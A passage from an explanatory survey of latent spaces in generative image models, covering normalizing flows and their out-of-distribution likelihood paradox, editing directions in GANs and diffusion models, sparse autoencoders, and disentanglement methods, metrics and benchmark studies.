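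log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is the log-density of the code under the prior p_Z, so it pulls codes towards the centre. The second measures how much f stretches volume around x. If f doubles all distances along a line, for example, the data are packed twice as densely as their codes, so the formula doubles the density. This term stops training from squeezing all images into the centre.

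Many flows compute f with coupling layers, which split the image into two parts, x₁ and x₂:

y₁ = x₁

y₂ = (x₂ + t(x₁)) · exp(s(x₁))

The functions t and s are ordinary neural networks and don't need to be invertible. The first part passes through unchanged as y₁, so the inverse pass can compute t and s again from y₁ and undo the change to x₂. The logarithm of the volume change is the sum of the outputs of s, so the formula is quick to evaluate. Later layers split the image differently so that every pixel eventually changes.

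Because f is invertible, the code contains everything in the image, including every generative factor. The raw pixels do too, since they are also an invertible code for the image. Invertibility guarantees that the position of a shape can be computed from the full code, perhaps with a complicated formula, but not that any single variable tracks that position. This is why the flows that Simon and colleagues trained without an orthogonality penalty could fit the data well and still fail to separate the factors into individual variables.

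The size of a flow's code makes it even harder to interpret. A dSprites image has 4,096 pixels but only five factors, so even if five latent variables tracked those factors perfectly, the code would contain 4,091 others. Some of the information in those variables is small random noise that training adds to the whole-number pixel values. Without this noise, the model's continuous density could become arbitrarily high at those values.

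Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, encoded the same image 40 times with different noise and averaged the codes. The image's edges were clearly visible in the average. Each part of the code still corresponded to a part of the picture, much as the pixels do.

Exact reconstruction is also a misleading test of a flow's generalisation. A flow trained without squares on the right still has a code for such a square, and its decoder returns the image from that code. This does not show that the flow can recombine what it learned, because combining the part of the code for "square" with the part for "0.8" is not guaranteed to produce that code.

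### Higher likelihood for unfamiliar images

Flows compute exact densities, so researchers hoped to use them to recognise unfamiliar data, which should get a low density, or likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that unfamiliar data can get a higher density than familiar data. They trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 images scored 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers scored 2.39, where a lower number means a higher density. Over 3,072 dimensions the gap is about 3,300 bits, so the typical density of a house number was about 2^3,300 times higher.

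A flow trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing. VAEs and PixelCNN, a model that generates images pixel by pixel, made the same errors. But a flow trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed that house numbers get a higher likelihood from a flow trained on CIFAR-10 because their pixel values have a similar average to those of the photographs but vary less, which places them in the dense middle of the learned distribution.

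Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the cause in the coupling layers. The volume term increases with the outputs of s, but large outputs would push the code far from the centre unless t first cancels most of x₂. The layer therefore learns to predict the pixels in x₂ from those in x₁. Because these pixels are often immediate neighbours, the prediction works on almost any smooth image, whatever it shows.

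To test this explanation, they made the networks for t and s narrower, so that they could not simply copy local detail. A flow trained on clothing then gave higher likelihoods to clothing than to digits, as it should, but one trained on celebrity faces still gave slightly higher likelihoods to house numbers than to faces.

Replacing the pixels with 1,792 features from an image classifier helped more. A random CIFAR-10 image then had a 73% chance of getting a higher likelihood than a random house number. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports that this figure can be below 10% with raw pixels. In this experiment, the classifier had already organised the images by content, which the flow had not done from pixels.

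### What researchers have found since

These results come from early flows. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), interest in flows declined around 2021 and 2022 and revived in 2025 with TarFlow, which uses transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *The Coupling Within* (2026) reports that TarFlow generates competitive images, helped by a little extra noise in its training data. The obstacles to interpretation remain, though, because the code is still as large as the image and its Gaussian prior has no preferred directions.

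Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, also explain why a flow can give digits a high likelihood without ever generating one. The probability of generating an image in a region is the region's density times its volume, so a very dense region can have a negligible probability if it is small enough. They argue that this happens around simple images, which vary in fewer directions and so occupy less volume. In their tests, a flow trained on clothing gave its own generated images lower likelihoods than digits.

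Even a perfect model can rank unfamiliar data higher. Kim and Yoon build on a formula for the difference in average log-likelihood between the training distribution P and another distribution Q, under a model p:

KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

H is entropy, a measure of how varied the data are. KL(P‖p) is zero for a perfect model, but the whole expression can still be negative when P is much more varied than Q. A flow can therefore assign a high likelihood to house numbers even if it has learned its training distribution well.

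Kim and Yoon then showed that an image's content matters little when a flow is used to detect unfamiliar images. Adding faint noise to the house numbers made them more varied, and a flow trained on CIFAR-10 could distinguish them from CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly. Their detection method adds more noise to images that a separate network scores as unfamiliar. It worked about as well when the flow was given only the noise.

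*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) provides evidence against the explanation based on variance. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the house numbers reversed the ranking, although it raised their pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. Lu, Hao and Chen also found the preference for simple images in diffusion models and in models that predict one pixel at a time, so coupling layers cannot be the whole cause. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) reports the same preference in a relative of diffusion models. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that speech models also give high likelihoods to unfamiliar data. Tables of measurements seem to be an exception. Kirichenko and colleagues found that flows ranked familiar data higher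 there, and *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) treats the problem as rare in such data.

Lu and colleagues trained Glow on a single complex image. It still ranked new images from simple to complex, and its ranking had a correlation of at least 0.84 with that of a Glow trained on all of CIFAR-10. Glow's design accounts for part of this ranking, since even an untrained copy produced one with a correlation of 0.48. But PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, no longer produced the common ranking when trained on one image. Lu and colleagues leave open why so many different networks share it.

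## Latent spaces in GANs and diffusion models

A GAN's training gives its latent variables even less guidance than a VAE's does. Zhou and colleagues write the objective as

min_G max_D E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where G is the generator and D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that image x is real. The code z enters only through the generated images G(z), so the objective favours no rotation of the codes over another. A standard GAN has no encoder, so it lacks even the accidental preference that a VAE's encoder noise can provide.

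Without an encoder, it is also hard to find the code for a real photograph. Researchers either search for the code whose output looks most like the photograph or train a separate encoder afterwards. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, tried both methods with PGGAN, an early high-resolution face generator, and got poor matches. For instance, reconstructions of East Asian faces tended to look Western.

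Most of this research therefore uses generated images, whose latent codes are known. The usual approach is to leave a trained GAN unchanged and look for a direction n in its latent space such that moving a code from z to z + αn changes one property of the image.

### Correlated factors and StyleGAN's second code

Older people wear glasses more often than younger people do. The coordinates of z are independent, so a GAN that reproduces this correlation cannot control age with one coordinate and glasses with another. When attributes are correlated, no code with independent variables is disentangled, whereas in the theorem by Locatello and colleagues a disentangled code exists but nothing distinguishes it from other codes. Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, give skin and hair colour as another example of correlated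 attributes, and look for separable parts inside the generator's layers instead of in z.

Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) argue in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* that the generator has to warp the latent space when the training images lack some combination of factors. For example, if no training image shows a square on the right, the generator should not produce one from any likely code. But the codes z are drawn from a Gaussian, which has no gap where that combination would be. Because of the warping, moving in a straight line through z may change several factors at once.

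StyleGAN, designed by Karras and colleagues, adds a mapping network that turns the input code z into a second code w, also with 512 numbers, which controls every layer of the generator. Because w doesn't have to follow a fixed distribution, its space, W, can have correlations and gaps. To test whether W was less entangled than the space of z, Karras and colleagues used classifiers to label generated faces for 40 attributes, then tried to predict each label from the code with a flat boundary. A separability score of 1 means perfect prediction, and higher scores are worse. They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), for which lower is also better.

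| Generator | Code | FID | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | z | 5.25 | 10.78 |
| Traditional with mapping network | z | 4.87 | 170.29 |
| Traditional with mapping network | w | 4.87 | 6.52 |
| StyleGAN | w | 4.40 | 3.79 |

Adding a mapping network to the traditional generator improved its images but made the input code, z, far more entangled, so good images are poor evidence that an input code is well organised. The entanglement score did improve for w, the mapping network's output, but the axes of its space, W, are still unlabelled.

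### Directions from principal components

In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, to look for axes. They sampled many codes z, converted them to w and applied PCA to the results. In a StyleGAN2 model of cats, they held the first eight components fixed and randomised the other 504. The cat's pose and the camera angle stayed roughly constant while its appearance changed. Fixing eight random directions had no such effect, so PCA had found some real structure.

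PCA orders directions by variance, though, and someone still has to look at the images and name each direction. Some of the largest components mixed several concepts. In a model of faces, one component combined head rotation with gender, although applying it only to the first three layers gave a rotation with less change in gender. Other side effects seemed to come from the training photographs. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, and turning a dog's head often opened its mouth.

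The effect of an edit also depended on the face. Adding wrinkles worked on adults but had no significant effect on children, and adding make-up did little to male faces. No component moved a face sideways, because the training set contained only carefully aligned faces.

Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, confirmed that GANSpace edits can be highly entangled, and got better results by replacing PCA with ICA. The improvement fits the theory of linear ICA, because Härkönen and colleagues had found that the principal coordinates of W were nearly independent and non-Gaussian. ICA therefore has a basis for choosing axes in W that it lacks in z. But an independent axis in W need not match a generative factor, especially if the factors are correlated.

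### Directions from a classifier

Shen and colleagues looked for directions in latent space that change named attributes of a face. They generated 500,000 faces with PGGAN and used a trained classifier to score each one for pose, smile, age, gender and glasses. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and used most of their latent codes to fit a flat boundary between the two groups. Moving a code along n, the direction perpendicular to the boundary, edits the attribute. The boundaries correctly classified at least 95% of the high- and low-scoring faces held back from fitting, and between 75% and 90% of all other faces.

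If each score is proportional to nᵀz, the code's distance from the boundary, then for Gaussian codes the correlation between two scores equals the cosine of the angle between their directions. The measured correlations were close to the cosines. For age and glasses, the correlation in generated faces was 0.35 and the cosine was 0.38. Moving a face 3 units along the age direction therefore also moves it 3 × 0.38 = 1.14 units towards glasses.

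The remedy is to subtract the overlap:

n_age − 0.38 n_glasses

This direction is perpendicular to n_glasses, so moving a code along it doesn't change the code's distance from the glasses boundary. In Shen and colleagues' examples, such corrections added glasses to a face without changing its age or gender. But when a code moved more than about 5 units from the boundary, where random codes almost never fall, the face no longer looked like the same person.

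The correction does not work in StyleGAN's W, where the directions for age and glasses are already almost perpendicular but moving along the age direction still adds glasses. Shen and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a single style in which ageing includes glasses. The follow-up paper, *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), measured the effect by scoring the faces again after each edit. The age edit in W raised the age score by 0.54 and the glasses score by 0.20. In PGGAN, the age edit raised the glasses score by only 0.08, although the two directions were much further from perpendicular. The angle between two directions therefore does not reliably predict how much editing one attribute will change the other.

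### An editing direction is not yet an interpretable variable

PGGAN's age direction is useful, but it fully meets only one of the three requirements for an interpretable latent variable. It has a name, which came from the classifier. It controls age in isolation only after a correction, which covers only the attributes that someone measured. It is also not repeatable, because an equally good PGGAN could have a rotated latent space in which the same vector has a different effect. A researcher could use the classifier to find the new age direction, but the consistency would then come from the labels rather than from the GAN.

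Even within one model, when attributes correlate, the best direction for reading a factor differs from the best direction for changing it. For example, n_ageᵀz estimates a face's age from its code z, but changing the age without moving the face towards glasses requires adding a multiple of the corrected vector, which points in a different direction. In a disentangled code, one latent variable could be used both to read the factor and to change it.

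### How far a direction can move an image

Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, measured how far such edits can go. They used BigGAN, which generates photographs in the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. For an edit such as zooming, they applied an ordinary zoom to a generated image and then trained a direction w to reproduce the result:

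w* = argmin_w E‖G(z + αw) − edit(G(z), α)‖²

Here w is a direction in the latent space of z, not StyleGAN's intermediate latent code, which is also written w. The number α sets the size of the edit, and the generator stays fixed.

The edits worked up to a point. Most generated objects sat at the centre of the image, and the edits could move the most common position to anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7 of the image's width or height. Vertical shifts of more than 150 pixels produced unrealistic images, as did zooming by more than a factor of eight. Other edits had no effect on some kinds of object. The colour direction turned red sports cars blue but left fire engines red, and no amount of movement along the rotation direction rotated a pizza.

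Jahanian and colleagues suspected that the limits on these edits came from the training data. For each edit, they sampled 100 categories and compared how far the edit could shift a category's average for the edited property, such as object size, with how much that property varied in the training photographs. Laptops, which appear at many sizes, were easier to zoom than robins, which vary less in size.

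| Direction type | Brightness | Horizontal shift | Vertical shift | Zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Curved | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

All these correlations are positive, so the data's variability matters. But even a correlation of 0.60 accounts for only 36% of the variance between categories, so other factors must matter too.

These results provide little evidence about extrapolation beyond the range of the training data. ImageNet contains some off-centre objects, so moving a typical object off-centre can stay within the support of the data. Turning a fire engine blue is closer to a test of recombination, because blue vehicles and fire engines both appear in the data but blue fire engines are very rare, and BigGAN failed that test. StyleGAN did produce green faces, which do not naturally occur in its training data, so not all GANs fail in this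 way.

Jahanian and colleagues also tried to extend the limits, using small GANs trained on handwritten digits. Adding edited copies of the digits to the training data allowed larger edits, and training the direction together with the generator helped further. This is better evidence that data cause the limits, because the experiment changed the data directly. But the added copies also extended the support of the training data, so the larger edits need not involve extrapolation. None of the methods worked on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, where joint training did worst.

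### What counts as the latent variable in a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns from training images mixed with Gaussian noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε

Here x₀ is the original image. As the step number t rises, ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the final version x_T is almost pure noise. The network receives xₜ and t and learns to estimate ε. At each step of generation, the network's estimate ε̂ gives a prediction of the finished image:

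Pₜ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε̂) / √ᾱₜ

A common sampling method called DDIM then mixes this prediction with a smaller share of the estimated noise:

xₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ Pₜ + √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) ε̂

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, the estimated noise is −0.5, and ᾱ rises from 0.64 to 0.81 in this step. The predicted final value is (0.5 + 0.3)/0.8 = 1, and the pixel moves to 0.9 × 1 − 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.68.

A diffusion model's starting noise, x_T, is its closest match to a GAN's z. The basic sampling method adds fresh noise at every step, so x_T alone does not determine the image. In DDIM it does, and running the steps backwards recovers approximately the noise that leads to a given image. But like a normalizing flow's code, this noise is as large as the image and has no meaningful axes. Preechakul et al. (2021) write in *Diffusion Autoencoders* that these latent variables "lack semantic meaning". Models such as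 Stable Diffusion run the process on a compressed version of the image, which makes the noise smaller but no easier to interpret.

With DDIM, treating the whole sequence of noisy images as the latent code adds no information, because x_T already determines the rest. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) found meaningful directions in the noisy images, but they identified them through how xₜ relates to the network's inner activations.

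Many image generators also receive a text prompt. A prompt is easy to interpret, but the user supplies it, and the noise determines everything it doesn't mention. Changing one property through the prompt can also change other parts of the image. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote prompts to change one property of an object, such as a dress's colour, while keeping the starting noise fixed. In a model called SANA-Sprint, the area outside the object changed by 0.39 on a perceptual scale where 0 means no change. When they instead added the difference between the two prompts' activations only within the object, the object changed about as much, but the area outside changed by only 0.15.

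### The bottleneck of the denoising network

Researchers have therefore studied the inner activations most. Many diffusion models use a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image to a small grid of features and then expands it again. In *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) edited the activations hₜ at the narrowest point, the bottleneck, and called the space of these activations h-space.

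Simply adding a shift Δhₜ to the activations has little effect because most of the resulting change cancels in the DDIM formula. In the numerical example, changing the noise estimate by δ moves the next image by −0.68δ through the predicted image Pₜ and by +0.44δ through the remaining noise. With smaller steps, even more of the change cancels. Kwon and colleagues therefore use the shifted activations to compute Pₜ and the original activations for the noise term. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) explains that the edits apply while the model forms high-level content.

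For faces, dogs, churches and bedrooms, Kwon and colleagues report that the same shift has a similar effect on different images, that larger shifts have stronger effects, and that shifts can be added together. A direction's meaning also seems fairly stable as the model removes noise. In *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026), images in different artists' styles formed separate clusters in h-space at every noise level tested. This shows that one can read an artist's style from the activations, but not that one can change it without affecting the picture's content.

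*Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) applies PCA in h-space, much as GANSpace did in W, but notes that h-space is not a complete latent representation. A U-Net's skip connections carry information around the bottleneck, so the bottleneck activations alone do not determine the image. They are useful for editing, but they cannot serve as the code z in x = g(z).

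To build a diffusion autoencoder, Preechakul and colleagues train an encoder to produce a compact semantic code, which a diffusion model uses as it turns noise into an image. The semantic code and the noise together allow almost exact reconstruction of the original image. According to *Diffusion Models and Representation Learning* (2024), changing the noise while keeping the semantic code fixed alters the image only slightly. The method therefore separates large-scale content from fine detail, but it does not separate the factors within the semantic code. The semantic codes also have no simple prior to sample from, so generating new images requires a second diffusion model fitted to them.

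### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that describes a model's activations using a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the standard form, which for activations a is

f = S(W_enc a + b_enc), â = W_dec f + b_dec

The function S sets most features to zero, and training makes the reconstruction â as close to a as possible. Each column of W_dec is a direction that one can add to the activations to edit an image.

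Because the method selects for sparsity, it can distinguish some axes from others. Suppose two features are each active in 1% of image patches, independently of each other. After a rotation by 45 degrees, each new feature is active whenever either of the old ones was, which is in about 2% of patches. The original pair is sparser, so the method selects it. Non-Gaussian factors help linear ICA for a similar reason.

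Xu and colleagues describe studies from 2024 and 2025 that used such features to steer generation, transfer visual attributes and suppress concepts. They trained 150 sparse autoencoders on two image generators and tested how well steering with a single feature could fulfil a request such as "red dress". To interpret a feature, they collected the 64 image patches that activated it most, each from a different image. They summarised these patches with SigLIP 2, a model that represents images and text in the same space. For each request, they subtracted the representation of "dress" from that of "red dress", chose the feature whose patches best matched the difference, and added its direction to the activations in the part of the image showing the dress.

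They tested 1,000 such requests, comparing each feature with the direction computed from the two prompts' activations. The best single features achieved 78% to 86% of that direction's improvement, depending on the generator, without needing the target image in advance. They used SigLIP 2 both to choose the features and to score the results, so the scores may favour features that suit SigLIP 2.

The edits also changed other parts of the image. Subtracting "dress" from the request improved the match for all 15 autoencoders tested on each generator, but did not consistently reduce these changes. With one red-dress feature, doubling the edit's strength did not improve the match but nearly doubled the change outside the dress. Xu and colleagues suggest that a feature's patches show what activates it, while the side effects depend on what its direction adds to the activations. Similarly, in GANs,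 the direction that best predicts age differs from the one that best changes it.

The features also depend on how researchers train the autoencoder. In one case, the autoencoder explained 99.97% of the variation in the activations while using only 1.5% of its features. Subtracting the average activation before training generally brought more features into use. Two autoencoders can therefore reconstruct the same activations about equally well but give researchers substantially different features to interpret.

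## What disentanglement training achieves and where it fails

GANSpace and sparse autoencoders look for meaningful directions in a trained model. Disentanglement training instead changes the training objective to encourage each latent variable to track one generative factor. Most early methods are VAEs with an extra penalty.

### Penalties that favour independent variables

β-VAE multiplies the KL penalty by a number β greater than 1. With a Gaussian decoder, this changes the best code in the same way as multiplying the pixel noise variance v by β. In the linear example with variances of 9, 4 and 0.5, a standard VAE with v = 1 uses two latent variables, but with β = 5 it uses only one. A heavy penalty can therefore remove the weaker factors from the code altogether.

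Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, split the average penalty into two parts:

E[KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))] = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

The KL term in a VAE's objective, averaged over images, is the sum of two parts. The first is the mutual information I(x; z), which measures how much the code reveals about the image. The second is the divergence from the prior of q(z), the distribution of the codes of all images together. β-VAE penalizes both more heavily. Penalizing the second pushes the latent variables towards independence, as intended, but penalizing the first discards information about the image. AnnealedVAE tries to limit this loss of information by holding the KL term near a target that rises during training. The model should then learn one factor at a time, starting with the one that most improves the reconstruction.

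FactorVAE and β-TCVAE keep the ordinary KL penalty and add a separate one for dependence between the latent variables, the total correlation:

γ KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ))

The total correlation is zero exactly when the variables are independent, and γ sets its weight. Computing it exactly would require the codes of the whole training set at every step, so FactorVAE and β-TCVAE both estimate it. FactorVAE trains a discriminator to tell real codes from shuffled ones, which take each variable's value from a different image. β-TCVAE uses a formula based on random samples.

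DIP-VAE pushes q(z) towards the prior by penalising the difference between the covariance matrix of the codes and the identity matrix. This is weaker than requiring independence, since uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other. Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023) give the example of X and X² in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*. If X is symmetric around zero, their covariance is zero, even though X determines X².

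Even a perfect independence penalty would not resolve the ambiguity in Theorem 1, because the twisted code for position and brightness also has a total correlation of zero. If these methods find the right factors, another bias must contribute, such as the VAE's tendency toward perpendicular effects.

### Scoring a code

Researchers measure disentanglement on datasets that list the true factor values for every image. Two of the most common metrics, the mutual information gap (MIG) and DCI disentanglement, start from a table of how informative each latent variable is about each factor.

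Suppose a shape can have four horizontal positions and two levels of brightness, all equally common. In code A, z₁ records whether the shape is in the left or right half, z₂ records which of the two positions within that half it occupies, and z₃ records brightness. In code B, z₁ has eight values, one for each combination of position and brightness, and the other variables carry no information. The entries below give the share of each factor's entropy that a variable accounts for:

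| Code | Factor | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Position | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A | Brightness | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | Position | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Brightness | 1 | 0 | 0 |

MIG is the average gap between the two largest entries in each row. Code A scores (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 and code B scores 1.

DCI uses a different kind of entry. A classifier, usually a set of decision trees, learns to predict each factor from the whole code, and Rᵢⱼ is the importance of variable i for predicting factor j. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) turns each variable's importances into proportions and combines the variables in a weighted sum:

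pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ

DCI = Σᵢ ρᵢDᵢ, with Dᵢ = 1 − H(pᵢ)/log M

M is the number of factors, H is entropy and ρᵢ is variable i's share of the total importance. In code A, each variable matters for only one factor, so DCI is 1. In code B, z₁ matters equally for both factors, so DCI is 0.

The two metrics therefore rank the codes in opposite orders. MIG measures whether each factor is encoded in a single variable, while DCI measures whether each variable encodes a single factor. DCI is closer to what an interpretable code needs, because no single name would fit z₁ in code B. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) also prioritizes this property and measures it with InfoM. For each variable, InfoM divides the largest mutual information with any one factor by the total across all factors. It then averages these shares and rescales the result to run from 0 to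 1. Like DCI, InfoM gives code A a 1 and code B a 0.

Mahon and colleagues describe a second flaw, which affects most metrics. A factor may depend on two variables jointly even though neither variable alone reveals anything about it. For example, the factor might be 1 when two binary variables differ and 0 when they agree. A metric that examines one variable at a time would miss this dependence.

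Mahon and colleagues trained a β-VAE on Shapes3D, a set of rendered images of a single object in a coloured room, and matched each factor to a different latent variable. A network that received the whole code predicted the factors with 99.8% accuracy. Predictions from the matched variable alone scored 19.9% after adjusting for chance, and removing that variable from the code lowered the network's accuracy by only 8 points. Most of the information about a factor was therefore available elsewhere in the code.

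Scores can also depend on the evaluation procedure and the data. Hsu and colleagues found that DCI changes with the maximum depth of its decision trees. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) reports that DCI and MIG need at least roughly 500 samples to be reliable. In one of its tests, MIG fell from about 0.8 to 0.2 as the correlation between factors rose from 0 to 0.99. A low MIG may therefore reflect correlated data rather than a poorly disentangled code.

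### The 12,000-model study

The 2019 study that contains Theorem 1 is also the largest early test of these methods. Locatello and colleagues compared β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and two versions of DIP-VAE. They trained each method on seven datasets, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds at each strength, for a total of 12,600 models. The seeds set the starting weights and other random choices in training. Every model had ten latent variables and the same network design.

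Four of the datasets were dSprites, Shapes3D, Cars3D (rendered cars) and SmallNORB (photographs of toys). The other three were versions of dSprites with random colours, noisy backgrounds, or patches of Munch's painting *The Scream* behind the shapes.

They used four metrics besides MIG and DCI. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores measure how well a simple classifier can identify, from the codes, which factor was held fixed while the others varied. SAP compares the prediction errors of the two variables that best predict each factor, and Modularity measures whether each variable depends on at most one factor. All the metrics except Modularity tended to agree, though how closely varied between datasets.

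The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in scores on average, and no method was consistently best. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. Seeds mattered enough that a run with a poor setting often outscored a run with a good one. If a paper reports only its best run, readers can infer little about how another run would score.

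The penalties achieved their immediate aim of reducing dependence between latent dimensions, but generally only in codes that include the encoder's noise. As the penalty grew stronger, the total correlation of these sampled codes generally fell, while that of the average codes μ, which researchers normally use as the representation, generally rose. The main exception was the version of DIP-VAE that penalises the covariance of the averages directly. The noise can hide dependence between the dimensions of the average codes, so these may be dependent even when the dimensions of the sampled codes are independent.

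Large differences between runs would matter less if researchers could pick out the good runs. Locatello and colleagues first tried measures that need no labels, including reconstruction error, the KL penalty and the full training objective. None reliably predicted disentanglement.

They then tested whether good settings carry over. In each of 10,000 trials, they used one metric, dataset and seed to choose the best method and penalty strength. They compared a model with that setting and a new seed against a randomly chosen model. The table shows how often the chosen setting did at least as well:

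| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different metric | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Random guessing would reach at least 50%. The only good result, 80.7%, requires labels for the dataset in question, and anyone with those labels could use them to train the model. Settings did transfer well from dSprites to its coloured version, but the two datasets are almost the same.

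Locatello and colleagues also tested the common argument that a disentangled code should let a classifier learn from fewer labelled examples. For each model, they trained classifiers to predict the factors from the code, then divided the accuracy after training on 100 examples by the accuracy after training on 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. On dSprites, classifiers were more accurate for models with higher scores, but this may be because the metrics partly measure how much information the code contains, regardless of how it is organised.

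Few of the models were well disentangled, so this negative result does not show what effect a reliably disentangled code would have. The study also tested only one possible use of such a code, predicting the factors. The finding about random seeds is harder to dismiss. The 2020 version, which added an eighth dataset and brought the total to more than 14,000 models, reached the same conclusions.

### When the factors are correlated

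The factors vary independently in the standard benchmarks, which favours methods that look for independent variables. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) removed this advantage in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. They trained 4,260 models, most of them with the same six methods, on versions of dSprites, Shapes3D and the robot dataset MPI3D in which two factors were correlated. In one version of Shapes3D, larger objects tended to appear at larger viewing angles.

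When size and angle were strongly correlated, two latent variables typically each encoded a mix of both. One increased size and angle together, following the main trend in the data, and the other changed the balance between the two. This is the same rotation that turned reading and arithmetic scores into general ability and a leaning towards arithmetic.

The prior explains why a VAE would prefer this code. Suppose people's height and foot length are Gaussian with variance 1 and correlation 0.8. If one latent variable controls height and an independent one controls foot length, the model generates tall people with small feet as often as tall people with large feet. The data contain far fewer of the former. The variables

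a = (height + foot length)/√2 and b = (foot length − height)/√2

are independent, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2, so a model that uses them can match the data exactly. Träuble and colleagues prove more generally that, if the factors are dependent and the prior is independent, a model can reach the best possible likelihood only with an entangled code.

They measured how hard it was to separate each pair of factors from the code, with higher scores meaning more entanglement. These are the results for Shapes3D, where σ measures how far the data stray from the trend line:

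| Correlation | Size and angle | Typical other pair |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (σ = 0.2) | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Medium (σ = 0.4) | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Weak (σ = 0.7) | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The effect was smaller on the other datasets. With strong correlation, the correlated pair scored 0.17 on dSprites, compared with 0.13 for a typical other pair. On MPI3D, the scores were 0.20 and 0.16. An overall disentanglement score could hide the problem, because the other factors were still well separated.

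A few labels removed much of the entanglement. In a trained model, Träuble and colleagues found the two latent variables that best predicted size and angle, fitted a linear formula from those variables to the true values, and replaced the variables with the formula's predictions. With 100 labelled images, the score at the strongest correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 labels reduced it only to 0.15. The linear formula failed in some cases, such as when a factor like colour had no natural order.

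### What pairs of images add

Supervision weaker than labels can also supply the missing information. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) analysed what several kinds can guarantee, including pairs of images that share a factor and pairs ranked by a factor. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) requires less information. Its method uses pairs of images in which some factors have changed and others have not, with no record of which changed. Two nearby frames from a video of a robot arm might form such a pair, since some joints will have moved and others will not.

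In the position-and-brightness example, pairs of images help distinguish the correct code from the twisted one. If two images differ only in the shape's position, one variable changes in the correct code, but both change in the twisted code.

Theorem 1 in the image-pair paper turns this into a guarantee. The factors must be continuous and independent, with the same distribution, and the true decoder must be smooth and invertible with a smooth inverse. The number of changed factors, k, must be fixed and known. If S and S′ are the sets of unchanged factors in two randomly chosen pairs, then for every factor i

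P(S ∩ S′ = {i}) > 0

The last condition prevents two factors from always changing together. With three factors, for example, one pair might share position and brightness while another shares position and size, so only position is common to both. Given unlimited data, any model of this form that fits the pairs perfectly then recovers the factors, up to their order and a separate transformation of each.

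The practical method, Ada-GVAE, doesn't require knowing k. It encodes both images and computes the KL divergence between the two encoder distributions for each latent variable. It treats a variable as shared if its divergence is below the midpoint between the largest and smallest divergences. For divergences of 0.1, 0.3 and 4.1, the midpoint is 2.1, so the first two variables count as shared. For each shared variable, the method then replaces both images' distributions with their average before the decoder reconstructs the images.

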